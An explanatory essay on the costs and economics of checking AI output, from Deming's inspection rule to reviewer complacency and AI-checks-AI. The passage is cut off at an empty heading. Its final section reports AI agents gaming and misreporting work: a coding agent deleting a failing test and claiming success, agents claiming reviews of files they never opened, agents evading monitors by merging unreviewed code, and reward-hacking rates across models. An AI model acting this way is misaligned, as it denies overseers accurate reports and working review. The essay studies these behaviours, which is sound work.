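Factories have long had to decide whether to inspect the parts they buy. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his book *Out of the Crisis*, compares two costs. One is k₁, the cost of inspecting a part. The other is k₂, the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting a finished product that fails because of a bad part. If a share p of the parts is defective, inspecting a part costs k₁ and saves p × k₂ on average, so inspection pays when

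p > k₁ / k₂

Above this break-even point, the factory should inspect every part, and below it, no parts. Parts from the same stable process all have the same chance of being bad, so if inspecting one is worth the cost, inspecting all of them is too.

A television maker that Deming advised tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit later cost 100 times as much, so testing saved money only if more than 1 percent of the circuits were defective. The actual rate was about 0.015 percent. The tests wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, and with 60 circuits in each set, the waste came to almost 10 percent of the cost of making the set.

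The rule depends on conditions that AI output often doesn't meet. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the rule assumes the factory tests every finished product and that this test reveals any bad part. But a wrong figure in an AI-written report may reach a customer. Deming thought that when a defect reaches a customer, the cost of repairs is only a small part of the loss, and that nobody can estimate how much business a company loses when dissatisfied customers leave or warn others.

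The process also has to be stable. Deming warns against skipping inspection when the error rate is unknown, and says a factory should keep looking at some of its parts even when it doesn't inspect them all. If quality swings unpredictably across the break-even point, he suggests either inspecting everything or using rules devised by Joyce Orsini. When k₂ is between 10 and 1,000 times k₁, her rule is to test 200 items from each batch and inspect the rest if any are bad. A firm whose AI supplier can change the model without notice may need a similar rule.

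Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. Papadakis, who supervised quality systems in manufacturing, found that Deming's rule worked well in several factories, but some of them had to keep inspecting every item indefinitely.

### Imperfect checks and work without AI

Checkers also miss errors. In another of Deming's examples, reviewing a bank transaction costs 25 cents, correcting an error later costs $500, and one transaction in 1,000 contains an error. If reviewers caught every error, the bank should review every transaction, because review pays for itself once the error rate exceeds one in 2,000. But Deming says a reviewer may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. A reviewer who finds half saves the bank an average of 25 cents per transaction (0.001 × 0.5 × $500), which is what the review costs.

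*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which covers software that reads figures from documents, gives one way to account for errors that remain after review. If checking a figure costs c, an error costs L, and a share r of the figures is still wrong after review, then review saves money when the software's error rate is above r + c/L. With a $1 check, a $100 loss and 1 percent of figures wrong after review, the threshold is 2 percent. If the software's error rate is below 1 percent, this review makes the results worse, so it isn't worth doing even if it is free.

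That may be true of reviewers who retype every figure and add their own mistakes. But a reviewer who changes only what looks wrong will probably leave fewer errors as the AI improves, so it is more natural to assume that a check catches a fixed share of errors.

Suppose a person can do a task for $60. An AI draft costs $1, and a check costs $15 and catches 90 percent of errors. When it catches one, a person redoes the task for $60. A missed error costs the firm $400. If the AI errs at rate p, the average cost per task is

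unchecked AI: 1 + 400p

checked AI: 1 + 15 + (0.9p × 60) + (0.1p × 400) = 16 + 94p

no AI: 60

Using AI without checking its work is cheapest when the error rate is below about 5 percent (15/306). Using AI and checking its work is cheapest between about 5 and 47 percent (44/94), and above that it is cheapest for the firm to do the work without AI.

| AI error rate | Cost unchecked | Cost checked | Cheapest choice | Spending on checks per task | Missed errors per 1,000 tasks |
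|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $241.00 | $72.40 | No AI ($60) | $0 | 0 |
| 40% | $161.00 | $53.60 | Checked AI | $15 | 40 |
| 20% | $81.00 | $34.80 | Checked AI | $15 | 20 |
| 6% | $25.00 | $21.64 | Checked AI | $15 | 6 |
| 4% | $17.00 | $19.76 | Unchecked AI | $0 | 40 |
| 1% | $5.00 | $16.94 | Unchecked AI | $0 | 10 |

Spending on checks is zero at the highest and lowest error rates. It rises from zero to $15 per task when the error rate falls from 60 to 40 percent, because the AI has become accurate enough to use but still needs checking.

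When the error rate falls from 6 to 4 percent, the firm stops checking, and missed errors rise from 6 to 40 per 1,000 tasks. The firm still saves money, paying $17 per task instead of $21.64. But even at an error rate of 1 percent, more errors get through without checking than got through with checking at 6 percent.

Most firms have tasks of varying difficulty, which can hide these changes. Suppose a firm has 1,000 easy tasks, 1,000 medium ones and 1,000 hard ones, on which its AI errs 8, 20 and 80 percent of the time. It checks AI drafts of the easy and medium tasks and does the hard ones by hand, so it spends $30,000 on checks. A new model then halves all three error rates. The firm stops checking the easy tasks and starts using AI, with checks, for the hard ones. It still spends $30,000 on checks, even though its total costs, including losses from missed errors, fall by 19 percent.

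The example assumes that people never make mistakes. If they made a $400 error in 5 percent of tasks, doing the work by hand would cost $80 with those errors included, and using AI and checking its output would be the cheapest choice up to an AI error rate of 57 percent.

Checked AI is worthwhile only if checking is much cheaper than doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of checking relative to the cost of the work determines whether AI pays in regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. Copying fields from a form takes longer than checking them, so AI can pay even if someone checks every field. In work that is mostly judgement, checking a decision can cost nearly as much as making it. In the example, if a check cost more than about $45, the firm would never buy one. It would use unchecked AI at error rates below about 15 percent and no AI above that.

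### Who pays for a missed error

Now suppose a missed error costs the firm only $100 because its contract leaves the other $300 to the customer. At an error rate of 20 percent, unchecked AI costs the firm $21 per task and checked AI costs it $28.80, so the firm stops checking even though the AI is no better than before. This saves the firm $7.80 per task but raises the customer's average loss from $6 to $60.

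| Firm's loss from a missed error | Unchecked AI is cheapest | Checked AI is cheapest | No AI is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Below 42% | 42% to 69% | Above 69% |
| $400 | Below 4.9% | 4.9% to 47% | Above 47% |
| $4,000 | Below 0.4% | 0.4% to 9.7% | Above 9.7% |

Two firms can use the same AI for the same task and spend very different amounts on checks. A hospital that checks every draft may have a better AI than a marketing agency that checks none.

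The firm's loss also depends on whether anyone notices the error. The median fine for US lawyers in the cases about false citations was $3,000. A lawyer who thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught expects to lose $300, leaving aside her reputation and the harm to her client. Courts could make her check more by raising the fine or catching more false citations.

Too much liability is also wasteful. If a court charged the firm $4,000 for an error that does $400 of harm, and the AI had a 20 percent error rate, the firm would do the task by hand for $60. Checked AI would have cost $34.80, including the harm from missed errors.

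### How long to check and when to stop

A check doesn't have to cost a fixed $15, because a reviewer can read quickly or slowly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for an error that may not be there. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The first minutes are the most productive, and the reviewer should stop when another minute costs more than it is likely to save. If a missed error costs L minutes of work later and repairing one that the reviewer finds costs R minutes, the best checking time is

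V = κ × ln(p / p*), where p* = κ / (L − R)

Checking isn't worthwhile when the AI's error rate is below a threshold, p*. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes, so p* is about 0.85 percent. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the AI errs 10 percent of the time, 9 minutes at 5 percent, and less than a minute at 1 percent.

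In all three cases, 0.85 percent of the finished work still contains an error. As the AI improves, a reviewer who follows the formula spends less time checking but lets just as many errors through, until the error rate falls below p* and checking stops. Missed errors don't jump at that point, unlike with the $15 check, because the reviewer was already doing almost no checking. The smooth version suits a task such as comparing figures with a source, while the abrupt one suits a check that a firm either buys or doesn't, such as a second doctor's opinion.

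Either way, the firm needs to know its AI's error rate. Lijo calculates that to be 95 percent sure the rate is below 0.85 percent, the firm must audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. In the $400 example, where the threshold is 4.9 percent, about 60 would be enough. But an AI with a true error rate of 4 percent has only a 9 percent chance of completing 60 drafts without a mistake. A firm that insists on this evidence may therefore keep checking for some time after it could have stopped, unless it pays for a larger audit.

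Stopping checks too early is usually a worse mistake than checking for too long. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold can save about 12 minutes per task, but the extra missed errors turn this into a loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes.

Lijo also tested AI reviewers on short business briefs, each with nine figures to check. When told the true error rate and the costs, the reviewers tended to check everything or nothing, and switched between the two close to the break-even point. When Lijo told them that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, they checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when they had the true rate. People might behave differently, since the AI reviewers were told the costs explicitly.

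### When the worker decides

In most workplaces, an employee chooses whether to check AI's work, and she bears the effort of checking but only some of the loss from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. A worker decides what share of tasks to give to AI and how hard to check the results. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She weighs her effort against her own reward for success and penalty for failure. Her employer has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

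The worker does everything herself, gives everything to AI without checking, or gives everything to AI and checks its work. She never splits similar tasks between herself and the AI, because if handing over one task makes her better off, so does handing over the next. Deming's factory inspects all its parts or none for the same reason.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how abrupt the switch can be with a numerical example of the model. The worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer, and the employer counts each point of the worker's effort as 0.3 points.

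Suppose the worker never finds an error when she checks. She loses 1.4 points in success by using AI (14 × 0.10), so she uses it if doing the task herself takes more than 1.4 points of effort. A worker who needs 1.3 points of effort does every task by hand, while a colleague who needs 1.5 gives every task to the AI and checks none. The colleague gains 0.1 points per task, and the employer loses 2.15.

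Better AI can make the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises to 70 percent, the worker loses only 0.7 points by using it. A worker who would spend one point of effort doing the task by hand now switches to unchecked AI, and the success rate on those tasks falls from 75 to 70 percent. A modest improvement in a worker's checking can also hurt the employer if it leads her to use AI before her checks are good enough to make up for its mistakes.

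Some changes in the model are gradual. A worker who already uses AI without checking can start to check a little, then more as her skill improves. Huang and colleagues also find that if each further increase in AI use costs the worker more than the last, she may give only some tasks to AI, making the switch more gradual. In a large firm, workers would also switch at different times, so total spending on checks would change gradually unless a new AI model led many of them to switch at once.

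The evidence for the model is thin so far. As an illustration rather than a test, Huang and colleagues fit it to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and got 15 cases completely right, compared with 17 alone and 14 for the AI by itself. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught only 9 percent of the AI's errors, but a difference of one or two cases could easily be chance.

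Employers can reward workers for checks that employers can observe, and in the model this makes checked use of AI more common. In practice, employers have to look for more than a record that someone opened the draft, because the physicians who edited faulty replies without fixing the errors would also have earned a reward on that basis.

### An economy that can't afford to check

Catalini and colleagues extend the argument from one firm to a whole economy. In their model, each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify,

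c = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes for a mistake to come to light, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within seconds that code doesn't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad bet. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, because the expert remains responsible even if reading the proposal took an hour. Experience makes checking faster, but not necessarily cheaper. An expert with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50 percent more per check.

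Firms automate a task when AI costs less than a person's wage. Verifying the result is affordable when the check costs less than the verification budget, the most the firm is willing to pay for a check. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are affordable to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify.

Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can do 60 cheaply and people can afford to verify 50, but only 30 are in both groups. The measurability gap is 10 percent, yet 30 of the tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the danger comes from these 30 tasks. They expect the number to grow as computing gets cheaper and fewer juniors learn enough to check AI, a decline Frey also fears.

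They call unverified deployment "privately rational" because a firm gets the full benefit of skipping a check but bears only part of the harm. In the example with the $15 check, if the error rate is 20 percent, a firm that bears the whole $400 loss would pay up to about $40 for a check before it preferred to do the work by hand. A firm that bears only $100 of the loss would pay up to $7.20, which is less than the price of the check, even though the AI and the checker are the same.

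Firms also check too little because others share the benefits. One firm's checks can produce tools, legal precedents and knowledge about failures that its competitors use for free. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the harm and so spend more on checking. They expect expert checkers to work mainly where failure is already expensive for the firm, as in health care, finance and defence.

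The model undervalues unchecked AI work. Its production equation assumes that AI work people can't afford to verify adds nothing to useful output. But in the $400 example, a system with a 1 percent error rate does 99 percent of its work correctly whether or not anyone checks, and leaving it unchecked is the cheapest choice even for a firm that bears every loss. Unverified deployment is a problem when firms ignore harm to others or misjudge the error rate, but not simply because a check costs more than it saves.

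### Whether human time has to be the limit

Catalini and colleagues assume that human time and experience will keep limiting how much anyone can verify. This is partly true by definition, because they count a check that a machine can do reliably, such as a software test, as production, and only checks that still need people as verification. The definition doesn't determine how many checks will still need people.

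Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a more specific reason to expect a limit. A person has to inspect at least some fraction of the output, so a task twice as large takes twice as much checking. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but checking still grows in proportion to the task. In Liang's simulations of work with the same amount of novelty, a more capable AI cut total human effort per decision by more than half. If effort per decision falls as fast as output grows, people won't run out of time for checking.

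Sampling weakens the limit further. In the $400 example, 60 clean drafts would justify stopping whether the firm then produces 1,000 drafts or a million, provided the AI and the tasks stay the same. As in legal document review, this helps only where the firm can tolerate some errors.

Liang accepts that with automated tests and formal proofs, human checking need not grow with the amount of output, although people still have to specify what they want. Catalini and colleagues consider using AI to check AI, but assume that the checker will share many of the first system's blind spots. They don't estimate how many, although the number greatly affects how much the checker helps. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI agents that vote on an answer and are sometimes all prone to fail together. In one of its cases, the majority is wrong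 about 12 percent of the time. A checker that errs 2 percent of the time in all circumstances would cut this to 2 percent, while one that always fails when the agents fail together would leave it at 12.

Even an independent checker may not stay good enough, because a fixed rate of false acceptances does more damage as real discoveries get rarer (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026, *NOVA*). Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and 1 percent of the wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposed results are correct, it accepts all 100 and nine wrong ones. If only one is correct, it accepts that one and about ten wrong ones.

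Human time is most likely to remain the limit for work such as corporate strategy, because no test can show whether an answer is right and mistakes take years to appear. A firm also can't easily learn its AI's error rate on such work, so it can't tell which side of the break-even point it is on.

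## Why spending on checking falls and how to tell the causes apart

People have stopped checking machines before, sometimes with good reason. Few programmers read the machine code that a compiler makes from their programs, and few lifts still have an operator. Spending on AI checks could fall because AI has become reliable, but it also falls when reviewers grow careless, run short of time or face no consequences for mistakes, so a fall alone is not good evidence of reliability.

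### Machines that earned trust

A compiler translates a program from a language people can read into instructions a processor can run. When IBM released its FORTRAN compiler in 1957, many programmers doubted that it could match code written by hand. Since then, compilers have translated most of the world's software, and when a popular one has a serious fault, many users soon run into it and report it. But in 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers, which they had found by compiling randomly generated programs. Programmers still had good reason to trust compilers, because such bugs rarely affect ordinary programs and testing a finished program also tests the compiler's work.

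Passengers could operate some push-button lifts themselves by about 1900, but many large buildings kept operators until the 1950s or later. By then, automatic lifts had been running for half a century and had safety devices that didn't depend on an operator, such as brakes that grip the rails if the cable breaks. Operators drove the lifts as well as watching over them, so only part of their wages paid for checking. Owners still pay inspectors to test lifts periodically.

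Compilers and lifts did the same job for decades, and people tended to notice when they failed. AI often lacks both advantages, since a supplier can replace the model without warning and a wrong figure in a report may never be noticed. The MASAI breast screening trial came closer to having both, because it used one version of the software and counted the cancers that screening missed.

If a firm stopped checking because its AI earned trust, the AI's drafts should contain fewer errors than before. The escape rate is a less reliable sign. In the earlier $400 example, missed errors rose when the firm stopped checking, even though stopping was the cheapest choice. To know whether the drafts have improved, a firm has to keep checking a sample.

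### Automation complacency

People can also check less carefully without deciding to. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each programmer, the agent wrote two correct programs, two with an error that made the supplied tests fail, and two with a silent error the tests didn't catch. The programmers knew the tests covered only basic functionality, but they still missed 43 of 71 silent errors. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

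Seeing the agent fail seems to have made programmers more careful only briefly, if at all. They caught half of the silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the difference is uncertain. Overall, programmers caught about 40 percent of silent errors whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

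Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap is the time needed to fix the error, so the gap doesn't prove that longer checks catch more. Participants' confidence was high in both cases, so a firm would learn very little from asking reviewers how sure they are.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports similar results from three experiments on reasoning, with more than 1,300 participants according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). People gave the right answer about 46 percent of the time on their own, 71 percent with correct AI advice and 31 percent with faulty advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Faulty advice lowered accuracy even when people had more time or were paid for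 right answers. But on these figures, people would do better with the AI than without it unless its advice was wrong more than about 62 percent of the time. Following the advice usually helps, which may be how the habit forms.

Experts are vulnerable too. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

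Checking depends on effort as well as trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé than those with a worse one and followed its recommendations blindly.

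People also miss rare items when no AI is involved. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells in images. When only 10 percent of the images contained such cells, the students missed 51 percent of those images. A majority vote among seven students made the result slightly worse, because most students tended to make the same mistake. So as AI improves and its errors become rarer, human checkers may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

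As AI makes fewer errors, paying checkers to stay alert also gets more expensive, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose checking a task carefully costs a worker $1 of effort, and the firm can see only whether the final result is right. If the AI errs 10 percent of the time, careful checking raises the chance of a right result by at most 10 percentage points, so the firm has to offer a bonus of at least $10 per right result to make the effort worthwhile. At an error rate of 1 percent, the minimum bonus rises to $100, and the firm pays it on nearly every task because nearly every result is right. A firm might sensibly refuse, but its workers would then have little reason to check.

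Complacent reviewers still open every draft, so the recorded fraction of drafts checked stays the same. But after a run of good drafts, they spend less time on each one, even when they aren't busy.

### Deadlines and budgets

Reviewers who are short of time often know they are checking less carefully than they should. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47 percent of developers said that reviewing less thoroughly than they want to has become more common for them since AI-written code arrived, while 19 percent said it has become less common. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42 percent and decreased for 13 percent. One developer said that colleagues who submit code "want an approval, they don't want a review".

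At the company that ordered twice the output, He et al. found that the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Together, these figures imply that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on 1.7 times as many. Total human review therefore increased, but each pull request received less of it on average. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comment doubled. This looks more like people reaching their limit than people deciding that AI-written code needs less attention.

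If people also check human-written code less, trust in AI can't explain that drop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46 percent for those without. Some pull requests in the second group probably contained AI-written code that left no trace, but the similar falls still suggest that reviewers had less time for everything.

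### When someone else pays

A firm can stop checking because its contract leaves most of the loss to the customer, as in the earlier liability example. It can also make other people do the checking, as Meta did when it began waiting for users to report lesser violations.

There is little direct evidence that firms cut AI checks for this reason, but the pattern to look for is fairly clear. Spending on checks falls after a change in contracts, insurance or law, rather than after a new model arrives. Customers then make more complaints and claims, while the firm's own repair costs stay the same or fall, so a firm that counts only its own losses would conclude that its AI was performing well.

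### Easier tasks

Spending on checks per task can fall because people give AI more of the work that never needed much checking. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in projects that merge some changes without review, 69 percent of AI-written pull requests that changed tests went unreviewed, compared with 41 percent of those that reorganised existing code and 25 percent of bug fixes. For human-written pull requests, the rates ranged only from 8 to 14 percent.

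Suppose half of a project's AI-written pull requests change tests and half fix bugs. At these rates, 47 percent go without review. If test changes rise to 80 percent of pull requests, the unreviewed share rises to 60 percent, even though reviewers treat each kind of change as before. A firm can detect this by comparing review rates for the same kind of task over time.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. It suggests this was because the tasks were easy, but it didn't test this. Reviewers also don't always choose sensibly what to check, since the study found that they gave less scrutiny to work from contributors with little ownership of the code than to work from core members.

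Review of AI-written code hasn't fallen everywhere. *3100 Opinions* found that the share of AI-written pull requests that got no review fell from over 50 percent to about 12 percent by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Duma and colleagues found a share of 61 percent, but they pooled all pull requests, which gave very active projects more weight, while *3100 Opinions* first calculated a rate for each project.

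### Cheaper checks

Better tools can make each check faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) introduces a display that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent made. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. A firm using such a display could spend less on checks without letting more errors through. But the display also made people more confident, which might lead them to check less later.

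Firms can also save money by choosing better which outputs to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but only 29.6 percent of the other's, possibly because the second system gave better signals about which answers were doubtful. A firm that switched to the second system would need about a quarter fewer reviews, even though the AI would be about as accurate.

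### Machines that check machines

In the vendor-sponsored LeadDev survey mentioned earlier, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations let AI agents review their own code. But Kerner reports that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code at 82 percent of respondents' organisations, and that 74 percent of respondents usually or always have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags. A person who looks only at the flags won't see errors the AI reviewer missed.

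The security software company StrongDM has gone further. One of its rules, listed in McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), is "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Agents write the code and test it against specifications and scenarios that describe what it should do. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for computing. That is at least $250,000 per engineer over 250 working days, so the company's total spending on checks may not have fallen even though its spending on human code review has. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the concern that existing regulation isn't ready to assign responsibility for software that nobody has reviewed.

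Automated checks can become much cheaper without getting worse. In the main tests in *SWE-VERIFIER*, one coding model solved 75.3 percent of tasks when it checked its own work at every step, about the same as without checks, but a run cost 3.35 times as much. With checks on only the 3.4 percent of steps that a small trained model picked out, it solved 77.2 percent and cost 9 percent more than without checks. Selective checking also raised a second model's success rate by 1.7 percentage points and its cost by 13 percent. For the first model, switching from full to selective checking would have cut the extra cost by 96 percent. These figures treat the small model as free to run, so the real saving would be somewhat smaller.

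How much a second model adds depends heavily on which model it is. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4 percent on its own. When it reviewed its own solutions, it fixed three and broke three, which left its success rate unchanged but raised the cost per task from $0.226 to $0.389. When Codex GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, the success rate fell to 82.8 percent. Claude's review of Codex's solutions raised their success rate from 71.6 to 89.7 percent. Both models are now outdated, but the result shows that review by a different model can make good work worse.

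A different model can also find errors that the first one misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the other company's model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different ones. Some of Song's records for the first model are also incomplete.

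Models miss many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Song reports that in one of its comparisons, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they chose at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time.

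Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of using several AI judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five small models, each prompted in two different ways, made ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4. This implies that when one of them was wrong, another was wrong too about 60 percent of the time. Used as a second opinion, it would catch about 40 percent of the first model's errors, not the 92 percent its accuracy suggests.

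The judges were choosing the better of two answers, which is easier to agree on than the location of a bug. Some of their shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Mixing in small models made the errors less correlated, but the mixed group's majority vote was less accurate, at 91.5 percent compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. Using a cheaper kind of judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text.

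A firm that replaces human reviewers with AI could record more checks at a lower cost while the same errors keep getting through. People have to recheck a sample of what the AI approved to find out whether this is happening.

### Checks that the law requires

Laws can keep spending on checking high even after AI has become reliable. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

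Suppose such a system reports 1,000 matches a year and 10 percent are false. Staff carry out 2,000 checks to find the 100 false matches. If a better system reduces false matches to one in 1,000, staff still carry out 2,000 checks, so the budget stays the same even though false matches are a hundred times rarer.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced AI to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A good safety record won't end the obligation. Private rules can work the same way. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the open-source project Debian that require human review of every pull request.

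Mandatory checks can still be poor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Seeing an algorithm's risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Even when the law fixes the number of checks, complacent reviewers can spend less time on each one, so spending can still fall.

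### Telling the causes apart

A firm has to compare its spending on checks with at least four other measurements to find out why that spending fell. Few firms have all of them, and only 22 percent of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users.

The table shows which way each measurement would usually move if only one cause were at work. Some causes look alike even then. Complacency and deadline pressure both produce quicker checks and more missed errors, but deadline pressure comes with a backlog, and reviewers are more likely to admit to it. Easier tasks can look like earned trust until the firm compares tasks of the same kind.

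| Cause | Escape rate | Cost per check | Fraction checked | Losses borne by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | Down while checks continue, but may jump when they stop | Same | Down | Same or down if the firm pays for its errors |
| Automation complacency | Up | Down | Same on paper | Up |
| Deadline and cost pressure | Up | Down | Down | Up |
| Losses shifted to others | Up | Same or down | Down | Up, and a larger share of all losses |
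| Easier tasks | Down overall, same for each kind of task | Down | Down overall, same for each kind of task | Same or down |
| Cheaper checking tools | Same or down | Down | Same or up | Same or down |
| Machines checking machines | Up if the checker shares the first system's blind spots, otherwise same or down | Down | Down for human checks, up for automated ones | Same direction as escape rate |
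| Legally required checks, which keep spending up | Down as the AI improves, if people check properly | Same | Same | Down as the AI improves |

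## Whether reliable output is evidence of alignment

A firm that has ruled out the other explanations may conclude that it checks less because its AI makes fewer errors. Fewer errors mean the system is more reliable, and they are also some evidence of better alignment, because many misaligned systems do visibly bad work. But they are much weaker evidence against the possibility that the system behaves well only where it expects to be checked.

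### Misalignment that reviewers can see

In everyday work, misalignment often looks like a shortcut. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a coding agent that had to convert tests to a new format. The agent deleted a test that kept failing, then told the user that the tests were converted. A reviewer who noticed would restore the test, and the firm would count that as rework. If a new model stopped taking such shortcuts, rework would fall because the model was better aligned.

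Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, had a language model look for two such behaviours in 8,600 real coding sessions. In overselling, an agent presents its work as more complete or certain than it is. In monitor evasion, it weakens the review of its work without permission, for example by merging unreviewed code. Of the sessions from a public dataset, 1.8 percent contained severe overselling and 1.9 percent contained severe monitor evasion. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1 and 0.0 percent.

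Milder misreporting seems to be far more common. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. So a little over half of all runs ended with a misleading report. In these runs, the agent missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where it opened every file. A firm that pays for such an agent to fully review another agent's work would often get only a partial review.

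The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, or cheating to pass a task. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The table adds four results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

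| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A firm that switched from one of the worst models to one of the best would probably notice that it had fewer corrections to make, and it might also avoid more serious problems. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes this argument in its headline, and some experimental evidence supports it. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later developed worse kinds of misbehaviour. If small and large misbehaviour usually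 occur in the same models, the small kind is a useful warning because it is common enough to count.

### Better skill can look like better alignment

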